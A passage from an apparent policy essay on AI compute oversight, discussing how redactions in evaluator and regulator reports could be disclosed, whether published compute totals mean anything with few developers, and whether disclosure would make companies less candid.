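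Transluce did win the right to state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access the company refused. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers of government documents lack such a right. The British prime minister, for example, must reveal that a passage is missing, but not whether the commissioner's conclusions depended on it.

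Companies admit these evaluators voluntarily, so they can bargain over the terms, but they would not have that leverage over a regulator with a legal power to inspect them. For compute oversight, a company could mark the passages it considers confidential and explain why, and the overseer could rule on each one. Courts already work this way. In the *Bartz* order, for example, the judge ruled on individual passages and gave reasons in a public table. Ministers could still remove material on national security grounds, but not to protect a company's commercial interests or their own reputation.

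The overseer would then publish the number of redactions, who asked for each one and on what grounds, and whether any conclusion depended on the missing text. METR took a step in this direction with its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reading the unredacted report and including a synopsis of the redactions in the public version. A legislative committee should receive the full text in confidence. Otherwise, ministers and companies could agree on a redaction that suited both, and nobody outside would be able to object.

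### Would the totals mean anything?

With only ten companies reporting, published compute totals would mostly be either too revealing or too vague to use. A specialist with satellite images and company announcements may already have a more precise estimate than a band from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The official band would still be a useful check on such estimates, because it would be based on reports that companies must file. But if only two developers remained, the regulator would have to give the band to the overseer alone, unless it was extremely wide.

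*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes this concentration as an advantage because a small number of large data centre operators could adopt common accounting methods for much of the industry. But having so few operators also makes their totals hard to publish.

The objection is much weaker for figures about the regulator. The number of requests it refused, inspections it made or rules it broke is informative whether it oversees ten companies or a thousand. In the invented report, the approving official turned down 10 of 130 applications and officials made four errors, and neither figure exposes a company.

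### Would companies be less candid?

A company that fears publicity may tell the regulator less. *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of a METR note, reports a similar concern that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. According to the summary, METR suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

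Developers almost certainly know how much compute they use, because they pay for it. They have more discretion in how they calculate the total. In the formula for cloud reports, a provider that estimated its customer's chips ran at 30% of their peak speed instead of 40% would report a quarter less compute. The billed hours would be the same in both cases, so the regulator would have to prescribe how to measure this share, and auditors would have to check it.

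Companies have more choice about whether to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. If more companies reported such mistakes, the published number of violations would rise, and newspapers might report that compliance was getting worse. If there were enough self-reported violations, the regulator could publish them as a separate total. It could also impose smaller penalties for them.

The schedule should do little to discourage companies from reporting their compute honestly, since the public never sees an individual company's figure. A developer just above the reporting threshold has a reason to understate its compute, but it would have the same reason if the regulator published nothing.
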